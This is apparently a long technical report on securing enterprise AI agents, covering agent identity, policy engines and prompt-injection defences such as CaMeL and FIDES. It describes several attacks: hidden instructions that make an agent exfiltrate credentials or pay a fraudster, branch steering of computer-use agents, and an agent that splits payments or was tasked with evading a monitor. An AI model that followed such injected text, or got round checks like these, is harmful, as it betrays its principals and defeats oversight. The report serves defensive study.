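In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram argues that treating an agent as a workload is not enough and that each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to an accountable owner. Companies currently register agents as human users, shared service accounts or workloads, but he points out that these categories were not designed for software that plans and delegates. A SPIFFE certificate can provide the identity, but the company still has to record who owns the agent.

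### Tokens that holders can only narrow

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorisation server each time it passes on a smaller set of permissions. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder restrict a token without contacting anyone. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can work out the key from the code.

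Suppose the contract database has a secret key, *K*. It issues a macaroon for Maria's task, and the procurement agent's software adds three restrictions, known as caveats:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "Maria's task")
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "supplier B's contract only")
*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "before 10:05")

Each code is the key for computing the next one. The sub-agent receives the label "Maria's task", the three caveats and the last code, *s*₃. To remove the time limit, it would need *s*₂, which it can't recover from *s*₃. It can still add a fourth caveat and pass the result to another agent. When someone presents the macaroon, the database recomputes the codes from *K* and compares the last one with the code it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

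Like a capability, a macaroon carries authority with the request. But a basic macaroon works for anyone who has it, so a thief can use it until it expires. It also doesn't record who added each caveat, whereas the OAuth token in the example identifies both agents. An agent can add caveats to narrow a macaroon's authority before passing it on, but it doesn't have to. If the language model decides which caveats to add, an email may cause it to add none, so fixed software should make that choice.

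### NIST's work on agent identity

In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for advice on a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would belong to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect agents to tools and uses OAuth for authorisation. Another candidate, SCIM, could help companies create and revoke agents' identities across many systems.

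The paper consists largely of questions, some of them hard. Should an agent's identity be permanent or last only as long as a task? How can a company apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do? If an agent combines data from several sources, how can the company tell whether the user may see the result? Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents within an enterprise and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. The procurement agent would be in scope, but an unknown supplier's agent that wrote to it would not.

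The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) summarises 1Password's response, in which the company argued that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including enrolment (registering an agent) and attestation (proving what software is running). 1Password and SpruceID, another respondent, both sell products in this area, so their responses are better evidence of what suppliers can build than of what companies need.

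NIST also heard from groups with broader membership. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, answered a separate NIST request about agent security. It warned that the identity systems organisations have put in place don't match the fine-grained control people expect. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions told NIST that the terms of each delegation should be open to audit. They also wanted a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did.

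The August post, which drew on the public comments, mainly argues that agents are bringing back problems identity specialists have worked on for decades, and that existing standards are the right foundation for solving them. NIST says companies can already issue tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one system. They can also use Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that someone who steals only the token can't use it.

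NIST is less confident about agents that act for consumers. An online shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password, and it has little or no control over how the agent identifies itself. Work on giving such agents their own credentials is at an early stage. Agents that run on an employee's computer, under the employee's account, raise a similar problem inside companies, because they can impersonate the employee and use all the employee's permissions.

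In October, Booth and three colleagues followed with a post on design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities, which NIST had announced in August as a guide to the identity and authorisation principles behind durable agent designs. The demonstration project was still being planned in November, so companies have NIST's principles but not yet an example system that its engineers have built and tested.

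### Why chains of agents are harder

The concept paper asks how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, but not what should happen when that agent delegates to another. Token exchange can record such a chain in the nested "act" fields. Under RFC 8693, however, a system that receives the token must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier agents are listed only for information. The finance system therefore can't refuse a request just because it distrusts an earlier agent in the chain. The authorisation server has to check for such agents when it issues the token.

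The standard also doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each step. It suggests limits on scope and lifetime but leaves it to the authorisation server's policy to impose them. NIST points to a proposed specification, Transaction Tokens, which would carry details of the original request along the chain and help ensure that permissions shrink along the way.

The procurement agent might also ask a supplier a question on Friday and get the answer on Monday, when its fifteen-minute token has expired. To continue, it needs lasting permission to obtain new tokens, which is close to the long-lived credential that NIST warns against. If Maria moves to another department over the weekend, someone must also find and cancel every permission that depends on hers, including those of the sub-agents. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists lasting authority for delayed work and repeated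 delegation among agents as separate cases that authorisation systems need to handle.

An agent may also act for several people in a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out. Suppose Maria may pay invoices and a company lawyer may read confidential settlements. An agent helping both with one dispute could combine their permissions, but it might then show Maria a settlement that only the lawyer should see. If it used only the permissions they share, it might be unable to do the job. A token with one subject doesn't specify which set of permissions the agent should use.

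When an agent works across companies, each company has to trust an authorisation server it doesn't run. A commenter on NIST's August post, who works at the security company Hushmesh, wrote that an agent inherits its operator's weaknesses, including those of the operator's staff, key management and policy systems. The last system in a chain that crosses several companies depends on all of those companies.

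### Duties as well as rights

OAuth tokens, SPIFFE certificates and macaroons help establish what an agent may do, but they don't show what it has agreed to do. Maria's token lets the procurement agent pay supplier B, but it doesn't record that someone must first compare the invoice with the contract. If the sub-agent's token expires before the sub-agent finishes the comparison, the authorisation server detects nothing unusual.

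Milosevic and Rabhi's burden, permit and embargo tokens can represent the missing duty as well as the permission. The agent's permit to pay would take effect only when someone had discharged the burden of checking the invoice, as with patient consent in the clinical trial system. The agent could pass that burden to the sub-agent. If the sub-agent stopped halfway, the burden would remain outstanding and the permit inactive, and a person could see which agent had failed to finish.

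Agents need different rules for passing on duties than for passing on permissions. Giving a sub-agent only some of an agent's permissions is usually safe, but if the agent passes on only part of a duty, someone must remain responsible for the rest. When a permission expires, the agent loses access, but if a duty isn't done by its deadline, someone has to deal with the failure.

For work between companies, Milosevic and Rabhi use federations, which are groups of participants from different organisations working under agreed rules. Federations give companies a common way to write down their duties to each other, though each company must still trust the other's records of which duties its agents have carried out.

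### What a valid identity doesn't show

When the procurement agent acts on the forged email about a supplier's new bank account, its certificate is still genuine, its token correctly identifies Maria and the agent, and the payment is within the token's scope. The finance system would accept the request unless the token had fixed the account number before the forged email arrived. A log of the delegation would accurately show that Maria's agent made the payment with her authority.

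Several readers of NIST's August post raised this objection. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does" within it. Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools or hand over to another agent halfway through a task, so the work can drift from what the person approved even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Behavioural trust scores and defences against prompt injection address parts of this problem, but neither establishes that a particular payment is correct. That requires checking the payment itself before the money moves.

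## What checks an agent's action before it takes effect?

A policy engine checks each action an agent proposes, such as a payment, before it takes effect. The engine sits outside the agent and allows, blocks or escalates the action. It descends from the reference monitor that James Anderson described in 1972, which checks every attempt to use data or programs.

### The reference monitor and its descendants

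Anderson designed the reference monitor for military computers whose users had different security clearances. Programs must be unable to bypass this checker or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included two related principles in their list. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object and being cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A missing permission then gets noticed, because a legitimate user is refused and complains. If the system allowed access by default, a missing prohibition could let an attacker in unnoticed.

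For the procurement agent, complete mediation means checking every payment request, even if the engine allowed an identical one a minute ago. Tamper resistance means running the engine outside the agent's process, so that code the agent writes can't alter it. A large language model is far too big to analyse in the way Anderson wanted, which is a good reason to keep it out of the checker. A small rule evaluator can meet or even exceed his standard. The one in *LEANGUARD* (2026) has a machine-checked proof that it returns "true" exactly when the agent's history satisfies the rule.

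NIST's zero trust architecture, SP 800-207, divides the check between two components. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource lets the request through or blocks it. A company can put enforcement points in front of its email server, contract database and finance system, and change the rules for all three in one place. But an enforcement point may lose contact with the decision point. Kaptein and colleagues recommend treating a timeout as a refusal wherever regulation requires guarantees, so the decision point has to be very reliable or the agents will stop working.

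The decision point needs rules written in a form that software can evaluate, which is known as policy as code. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, uses a language called Rego, and AWS developed one called Cedar. Engineers can review, test and track these rules like any other code, and can change a payment limit without modifying the agent.

### A payment request, step by step

A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid", identifies a principal, an action and a resource, and may add conditions, as *AutoCedar* (2026) explains. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". This rule lets the procurement agent pay up to $10,000 by itself, and more if a manager has approved:

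```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"procurement-agent",
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource == System::"finance-system"
)
when { context.amount <= 10000 || context.manager_approved };
```

Suppose the agent wants to pay the $18,400 invoice.

1. The model writes a tool call that asks for a payment of $18,400 and gives the supplier's account number.
2. A gateway, which is the enforcement point, intercepts the call. It takes the agent's identity from the signed token and looks up whether a manager has approved this payment. It doesn't accept the model's word for either.
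3. The gateway sends these facts to the policy engine.
4. The engine evaluates the rule. The amount is over $10,000 and no manager has approved it, so the rule doesn't apply, and Cedar refuses the request by default.
5. The gateway withholds the payment, records the decision and returns an error to the agent. If a manager later approves the payment and the agent asks again, the gateway forwards exactly the call that the engine checked.

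The wording of the rule affects what happens when Cedar can't evaluate it. If the approval record is missing, Cedar skips the rule and refuses the payment. If the rule were instead written as a general permission plus a "forbid" for large unapproved payments, Cedar would skip the "forbid" and let the payment through. Cedar's validator is designed to catch such gaps in advance.

AWS has sold this arrangement as a service since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts agents' tool calls and checks each one against Cedar rules, which security and compliance teams can change without modifying the agent.

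A refusal doesn't have to end the task. When the policy engine in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks an action, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default it tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue. This lets useful work continue, but the model may also look for another way to reach the same result. The procurement agent might, for instance, request two payments of $9,200.

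### Why a rule about one action is not enough

Each of those $9,200 payments satisfies the Cedar rule. A checker can detect that the agent has split an invoice only if it takes earlier payments into account. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential file over the report, and runs the same upload command again. A checker that considers only the command must either allow both uploads or block both.

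Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = the probability that action *s* violates the policy

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. *P* is the path so far, and *s* is the action the agent proposes. Σ is information the organisation keeps across all its agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The function must be deterministic so an auditor with the same inputs gets the same answer.

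Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list of permissions and 1 if it isn't. The Cedar rule also uses the amount and the approval. The paper's abstract calls prompts a special case, but the formal definition excludes them because they don't evaluate any proposal.

To combine several policies, the engine computes the probability that the action violates at least one:

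*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *π*ₙ)

It then lets the action through, pauses it for a correction or approval, or blocks it, depending on *v*. Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of about 0.49, so a few low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. The formula gives a true probability only if the violations are independent, and violations of two policies about confidential data probably aren't.

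A more basic problem is that current engines produce severity scores rather than tested probabilities, as Kaptein and colleagues admit. They also ran no experiments, and two of the three work for Kyvvu, a company that makes such an engine. Their case for looking at the path doesn't depend on the probabilities, though, since six of their eight sample policies return only 0 or 1.

Existing policy engines weren't designed to track an agent's earlier actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as stateless by design and leaves rules about an agent's history to future work. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that passing the history to such an engine with each request is slow and error-prone. Kaptein and colleagues avoid most of the overhead by keeping a short summary, such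 as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether anyone has approved the task. This is enough for most rules, provided that the gateway, not the agent, keeps the summary.

### Two older designs with a memory

Rules that depend on history are older than AI agents. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall model for consultants who advise competing companies. A new consultant may read any bank's files, but after reading one bank's files may not read a rival's. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because what the consultant may read depends on what he or she has already read. Kaptein and colleagues include a similar barrier among their sample policies and keep its records in Σ so that it covers several agents at once.

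Applying the wall directly would make the procurement agent useless, because reading supplier A's contract would permanently bar it from reading supplier B's. A company can instead apply the wall to each task separately and start the next task with an empty prompt. This is a structural transfer, and it improves on the original in one respect, because a consultant can't forget a client's files on request. The separation fails if the agent saves supplier A's prices in its long-term memory and retrieves them during the next task.

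In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what a checker can achieve if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. He modelled the checker as a security automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each step of the program moves the automaton to a new state. If the rules allow no move for the next step, the checker halts the program before it takes that step. *Agentproof* (2026) compiles rules for agents into automata of this kind. Its monitor looks up the next state in a table, so the time needed to check an event doesn't grow with the number of earlier steps.

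Schneider proved that such a checker can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at some definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation. "Never pay an unapproved supplier" is a safety property, but "Pay every valid invoice eventually" isn't, because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still do so. The checker also can't guarantee that supplier B learns nothing about supplier A's prices. The agent could offer B less because of A's price without mentioning it. Ruling that out would require comparing this run with one in which A's price was different, and the checker observes only one run. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge the same limits for their own engine.

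Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also insert or suppress actions. This matters for agents because a company usually wants its engine to hold a payment until somebody has made a phone call, rather than shut down the agent.

### Holding a payment after a suspicious change

The forged email about a supplier's new bank account shows how such a rule works. The company wants to hold a payment if the bank details changed after the agent read an email from an unverified sender. *VIGIL* (2026) observes that a rule about a path has to select certain steps, put them in order, and often tie them to the same value. Here the steps are reading the email, changing the details and paying, and the last two must concern the same supplier. In Kaptein and colleagues' notation:

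*π* is 1 if the agent read an email from an unverified sender and later changed the payee's bank details, and nobody has confirmed the new details since. Otherwise, *π* is 0.

The engine doesn't need to search the whole path each time. It can keep one mark for the current task and one for each supplier:

| Event | What the engine records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an email from an unverified sender | Marks the task | Allow |
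| The agent changes supplier B's bank details | Marks supplier B | Allow |
| A week later, the agent requests a payment to supplier B | Nothing new | Hold |
| An employee phones supplier B on a number from the contract and confirms the details | Removes supplier B's mark | |
| The agent requests the payment again | Nothing new | Allow |

The payment happens a week after the email, probably as part of a different task, so the supplier's mark has to be in Σ. Some products' rules don't cover that much history. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules about an agent's history, written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, but each rule can use only events from the same session. One of AWS's example rules permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. This would block a transfer to an account number the model had invented, but not to a fraudster's account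 that was already in the company's records.

The rule for supplier B also depends on what "unverified" means. If it means an address that isn't in the supplier's file, the rule won't catch a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. The rule will also hold some legitimate payments, because a procurement agent routinely reads strangers' emails and the engine can't determine whether one of them prompted the change. Limiting the rule to emails that mention supplier B would cause fewer false alarms, but an attacker could then leave out the name. Using data labels to track untrusted text through the system is more precise but needs more machinery.

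### What the tests have found

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one of the first policy engines for agents. Each rule has a trigger (such as a proposed money transfer), a condition to check, and a response (such as asking the user or stopping). Wang and colleagues tested the engine on risky user instructions, such as running dangerous code or having a simulated household robot pour water on a laptop, but not on instructions that an attacker had hidden in other text.

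In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules for that task alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change would allow anything new. Progent applies changes that only remove permissions, and any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant hidden instructions. AgentDojo puts them in the emails, files and web pages of a simulated workplace, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) does something similar in ten other settings.

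Tether, from Google DeepMind, is for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out from the operating system what the command did, and applies the changes to the original only if the rules allow them. Sistla and colleagues tested it by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for programming agents. Two smaller tests also used AgentDojo. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent with hand-written rules, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) put a gateway with a strict list of allowed actions in front of two current models.

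| Engine and test | Attacks or unsafe actions | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, risky code | Flagged over 90% | |
| AgentSpec, household robot | Completed hazardous tasks fell to 0%, from as much as 79% in one category | Completion fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion stayed about the same |
| Progent, ASB | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed about the same |
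| Progent with hand-written rules, AgentDojo | No attack succeeded | Under attack, 59.7% completion in banking and 88.5% in office work |
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking | No attack succeeded, with or without the gateway | Completion fell from 100% to 80% |
| Tether, programming agents | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope | Wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs |

Evaluating the rules adds little delay. AgentSpec's checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds to finish a task. In Tallam's measurements, decisions took microseconds. Finding out what an action really does can take much longer. Tether's command tracing slowed the experiments considerably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it.

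The fall in attack success on AgentDojo probably overstates what an engine would add today, because Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The two 2026 models in the aiAuthZ test resisted every attack without help, though there were only 20 trials per condition. The gateway therefore prevented no attacks in that test, and it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An engine could still help against a determined attacker, who would try more than one kind of attack, but companies should expect it to block some legitimate work even when no one is attacking.

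Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which simple checks raised the success rate by blocking an action that would have corrupted a database beyond recovery. But the checks in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had no significant effect. The benefit seems to depend on how often an agent makes mistakes that the checks cover.

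### Are the checks really deterministic?

People who build policy engines often call them deterministic, meaning that the same request and rules always produce the same decision. This is true of the Cedar rule for payments, but less clearly true of a whole system, because a language model can influence the decision in other ways.

*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft blog post about the company's open-source toolkit, promises "deterministic policy enforcement". The toolkit's engine matches each action against fixed patterns, but it also has a "semantic intent classifier" that looks for dangerous goals regardless of phrasing. The post doesn't specify whether the classifier is a language model. If it is, a small change in wording could alter its answer, and an attacker could search for wording that gets past it.

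In Progent, a model writes the rules. The solver prevents the model from adding permissions without approval, but in the main experiments Shi and colleagues approved every addition automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent attack success rate therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules more than how well the solver protects against bad rules. When a careful person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, attack success fell to zero. Only 6 percent of changes were additions, so the reviewer's workload may be manageable.

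Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with a language-model checker, the auto mode of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The model caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of harmless runs. Giving it Tether's rules in writing reduced the false alarms to 3.5 percent, but it then caught only 89.2 percent of attacks. Its verdicts could also vary on the same run. The test conditions favoured Tether, because the researchers had refined its rules on runs from the benchmarks and counted only attacks that it could model. They also concede that no rule-based monitor can recognise some attacks, such as malicious code that an agent writes into a file it is allowed to edit. A language model, though fallible, may still help against those attacks.

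Kaptein and colleagues suggest a way to combine a model's verdict with a fixed rule. The verdict can be another recorded step on the path, and the rule can then use it, for example by holding any payment the model has flagged. An auditor can reproduce the decision from the recorded verdict, though not the verdict itself.

Even a fully deterministic engine can give the same wrong answer every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, the text describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule requires an amount below 500, so it would always refuse a refund of exactly $500.

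### Actions that bypass the checkpoint

Anderson's requirement that programs can't bypass the checker is hard to meet for agents. AWS describes its gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but adds that it covers tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". If the procurement agent also had a password for the finance system, it could pay invoices without going through the gateway. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it has a similar gap because it can't check tools built into the agent.

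Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, in which no action can take effect without a check, from voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks for a check and could skip it. They consider only enforced compliance adequate. Agents call Kyvvu's own engine before each step, so its checks are enforced only if no code in the agent can omit the call. A company can also enforce checks by giving the gateway the only credential that the finance system accepts.

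Agents that run code are harder to contain because one command can do many things. Sistla and colleagues told an AI agent to get past Tether by leaking a secret file or changing a protected one. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version, which did not track hard links, which give one file two names. After two rounds of repairs, the agent never succeeded. Tether also blocks some fast methods of moving data that its tracing would miss.

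The operating system can also restrict an agent's actions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes running an agent in a compartment of seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of correctness. The compartment connects only to the functions that the task needs, so even an attacker in full control of the agent cannot call any others.

If the record is wrong, an attacker can get past a rule about history without avoiding the checkpoint. For example, the payment to supplier B goes through if nobody logged the change of bank details. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats trustworthy records of where data came from as a prerequisite for such rules. InfoQ (2026) reports similar conditions for Dogwood's open-source version, including trusted timestamps and authenticated events. AWS intends that version for testing the language, not for production.

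### Missing rules and the work of writing them

With fail-safe defaults, the engine refuses any action that no rule allows, so people notice many of the missing rules. These defaults don't help when a permission is too broad. If a rule lets the agent pay any approved supplier and doesn't exclude duplicate invoices, the engine will apply the rule correctly and allow the same bill to be paid twice. According to the post about Microsoft's toolkit, no built-in set of rules is exhaustive, and customers must adapt the samples before using them.

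Adapting them takes a lot of skilled work. Sistla and colleagues needed 24 rules, plus many exceptions, for their benchmarks alone. They recall that the security community took around five years to develop practical rules for SELinux, a security system for Linux. *NOMOS* (2026) argues that with hand-written checks "the bottleneck simply moves from the model to the policy engineer". For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked better permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority for AI security.

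Language models can write first drafts of the rules. AWS's service turns plain English into Cedar, and in the AgentSpec experiments OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87 percent of risky code. Reviewers should look for the kinds of mistakes o1 made. Some of its rules protected only the files mentioned in the examples and missed similar ones. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a written policy often leaves out exceptions that its writers took for granted, and a model can only guess at those.

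A proof can show whether a set of rules has a particular property. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help prove seven properties of their rules, including that no permitted sequence of actions sends secret data to an outside host. The proofs cover sequences of any length, but only the seven properties someone thought to specify. The guarantees hold only if Tether correctly identifies what each command does.

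Kaptein and colleagues suggest that compliance staff start from templates, such as "this type of action needs prior approval", and fill in the details. They also advise running a new rule for a while without letting it block anything. For the rule about changed bank details, the company could count the payments the rule would have held in a month and check how many were legitimate.

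## How can untrusted text be kept from steering an agent?

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows instructions in text that it should only read, such as an email, web page or file written by a stranger. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent problem reports about a software project. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud passwords, send it to an outside server and delete the project's history. The agent can do all three because it has the developer's permissions.

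A policy engine can block such steps if somebody has written a rule against them. Other designs are meant to keep outside text from determining the agent's actions.

### Why injection works

A language model has no separate input for instructions. An agent's software keeps a list of messages, each marked with a role such as "user" or "tool", but joins them into one string before it queries the model (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Maria's request and supplier B's invoice therefore reach the model as the same kind of text.

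The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model doesn't offer this separation, because it processes untrusted text, such as an invoice, in the same way as the user's request.

Developers can train models to ignore instructions in tool results, or add a filter that looks for suspicious text. Both reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither is guaranteed to stop them all. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every attack in a fixed set against GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded.

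In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on the current kind of model. They assume that an attacker can fool the model, and look for useful agents that would be safe anyway.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

Information flow control is an older answer to this kind of problem from computer security. In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed labeling every piece of data and arranging the labels in a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a lowest label at or above both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes that label. Information may move up the order but not down. In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied similar rules to integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted. In one version, a program's integrity drops to that of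 the least trustworthy data it has read.

The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with U above T:

T + T = T
T + U = U
U + U = U

Maria's request is labeled trusted (T) and a supplier's email is labeled untrusted (U). A payment request that depends on both is U, so a rule that payments must be T would block it. Costa and colleagues also label data with the people who may read it. Only people allowed to read both of two documents may read text that combines them, so an email to supplier B could not contain anything from supplier A's contract.

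A checker can follow each value through an ordinary program line by line, but any word of a language model's prompt may affect any word of its output. Once the model has read one untrusted email, it is safest to label everything it then produces as untrusted, but this greatly limits what the agent can do. Costa and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. No attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in banking and from 93.3 to 20.0 percent in Slack, a workplace messaging program.

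Applying information flow control to agents therefore requires changing their structure. To make the labels useful again, engineers have to keep untrusted text out of the prompt of the model that chooses the actions.

### Six patterns that restrict the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to keep untrusted text from steering an agent. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

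| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results cannot change the list of actions that the model chose at the start | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
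| Map-reduce | A model call that reads one document cannot take harmful actions or affect how the agent reads other documents | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
| Dual LLM | The model that controls the tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt the values that the agent extracts from it |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text cannot change a program that the model wrote beforehand | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
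| Context-minimisation | The user's own words cannot influence the final reply, because the software deletes them first | Influence the reply through the search results |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" illustrates map-reduce with an agent that looks for this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, one malicious file could tell the agent to send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file can get itself sent to accounts, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a real invoice.

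The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is more flexible. The model without tools might extract an email address from a message, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as $VAR$. The model with tools can then output an instruction to send an email to $VAR$ without receiving the address.

### CaMeL and a malicious invoice

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels to data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies at every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues call the information attached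 to each value "capabilities", but these are labels on data, unlike the handles that Dennis and Van Horn described.

Suppose Maria asks the procurement agent to pay supplier B's latest invoice if the price matches the contract. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender="supplier B")
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract the amount and account", email)
contract = get_contract("supplier B")

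if invoice.amount == contract.price:
    create_payment("supplier B", invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

A fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sent an invoice for the correct price, $18,400, but with the fraudster's own account number. The email also contains hidden instructions for the agent to reply with supplier A's contract, C-1047.

1. The privileged model writes the program before any software opens the email. It sees Maria's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the invoice.
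2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside the company.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. Even if it follows the hidden text, it can't send anything. It returns an amount and an account number, and the interpreter gives both of them the email's label.
4. The interpreter fetches supplier B's contract and finds that the amounts match. No line of the program sends a contract to anyone, so C-1047 stays in the database.
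5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which accepts account numbers only from the company's own supplier records. This number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

Without that policy, CaMeL would have paid the fraudster while following its plan exactly. A better program would have taken the account number from the supplier records and paid the real supplier.

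### Deciding one step at a time

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that can't plan everything in advance. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden data to choose its next step. It can then query a quarantined model and limit the answer to, say, yes or no. For example, the procurement agent could check whether an email contains an invoice. A company's policy might let the planner act on the answer because a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, but an attacker could still cause the answer to be wrong.

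On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced that number to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of this test because few of the tasks needed them.

### Extending the designs in 2026

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many possible situations. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo.

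Attackers can exploit those branches. Most of the plans include steps for closing a cookie notice, so an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker picks a harmful route through a plan without adding anything to it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a design that gives each branch its own list of permitted destinations and tools. COBRA also asks the user for any security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorised source supplies.

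Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different weakness in systems of several agents. In a database of job applicants, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. They then asked a system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. Every agent in the system ran CaMeL. The coordinating agent never let its planner see the database text, but it pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, and its planner added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

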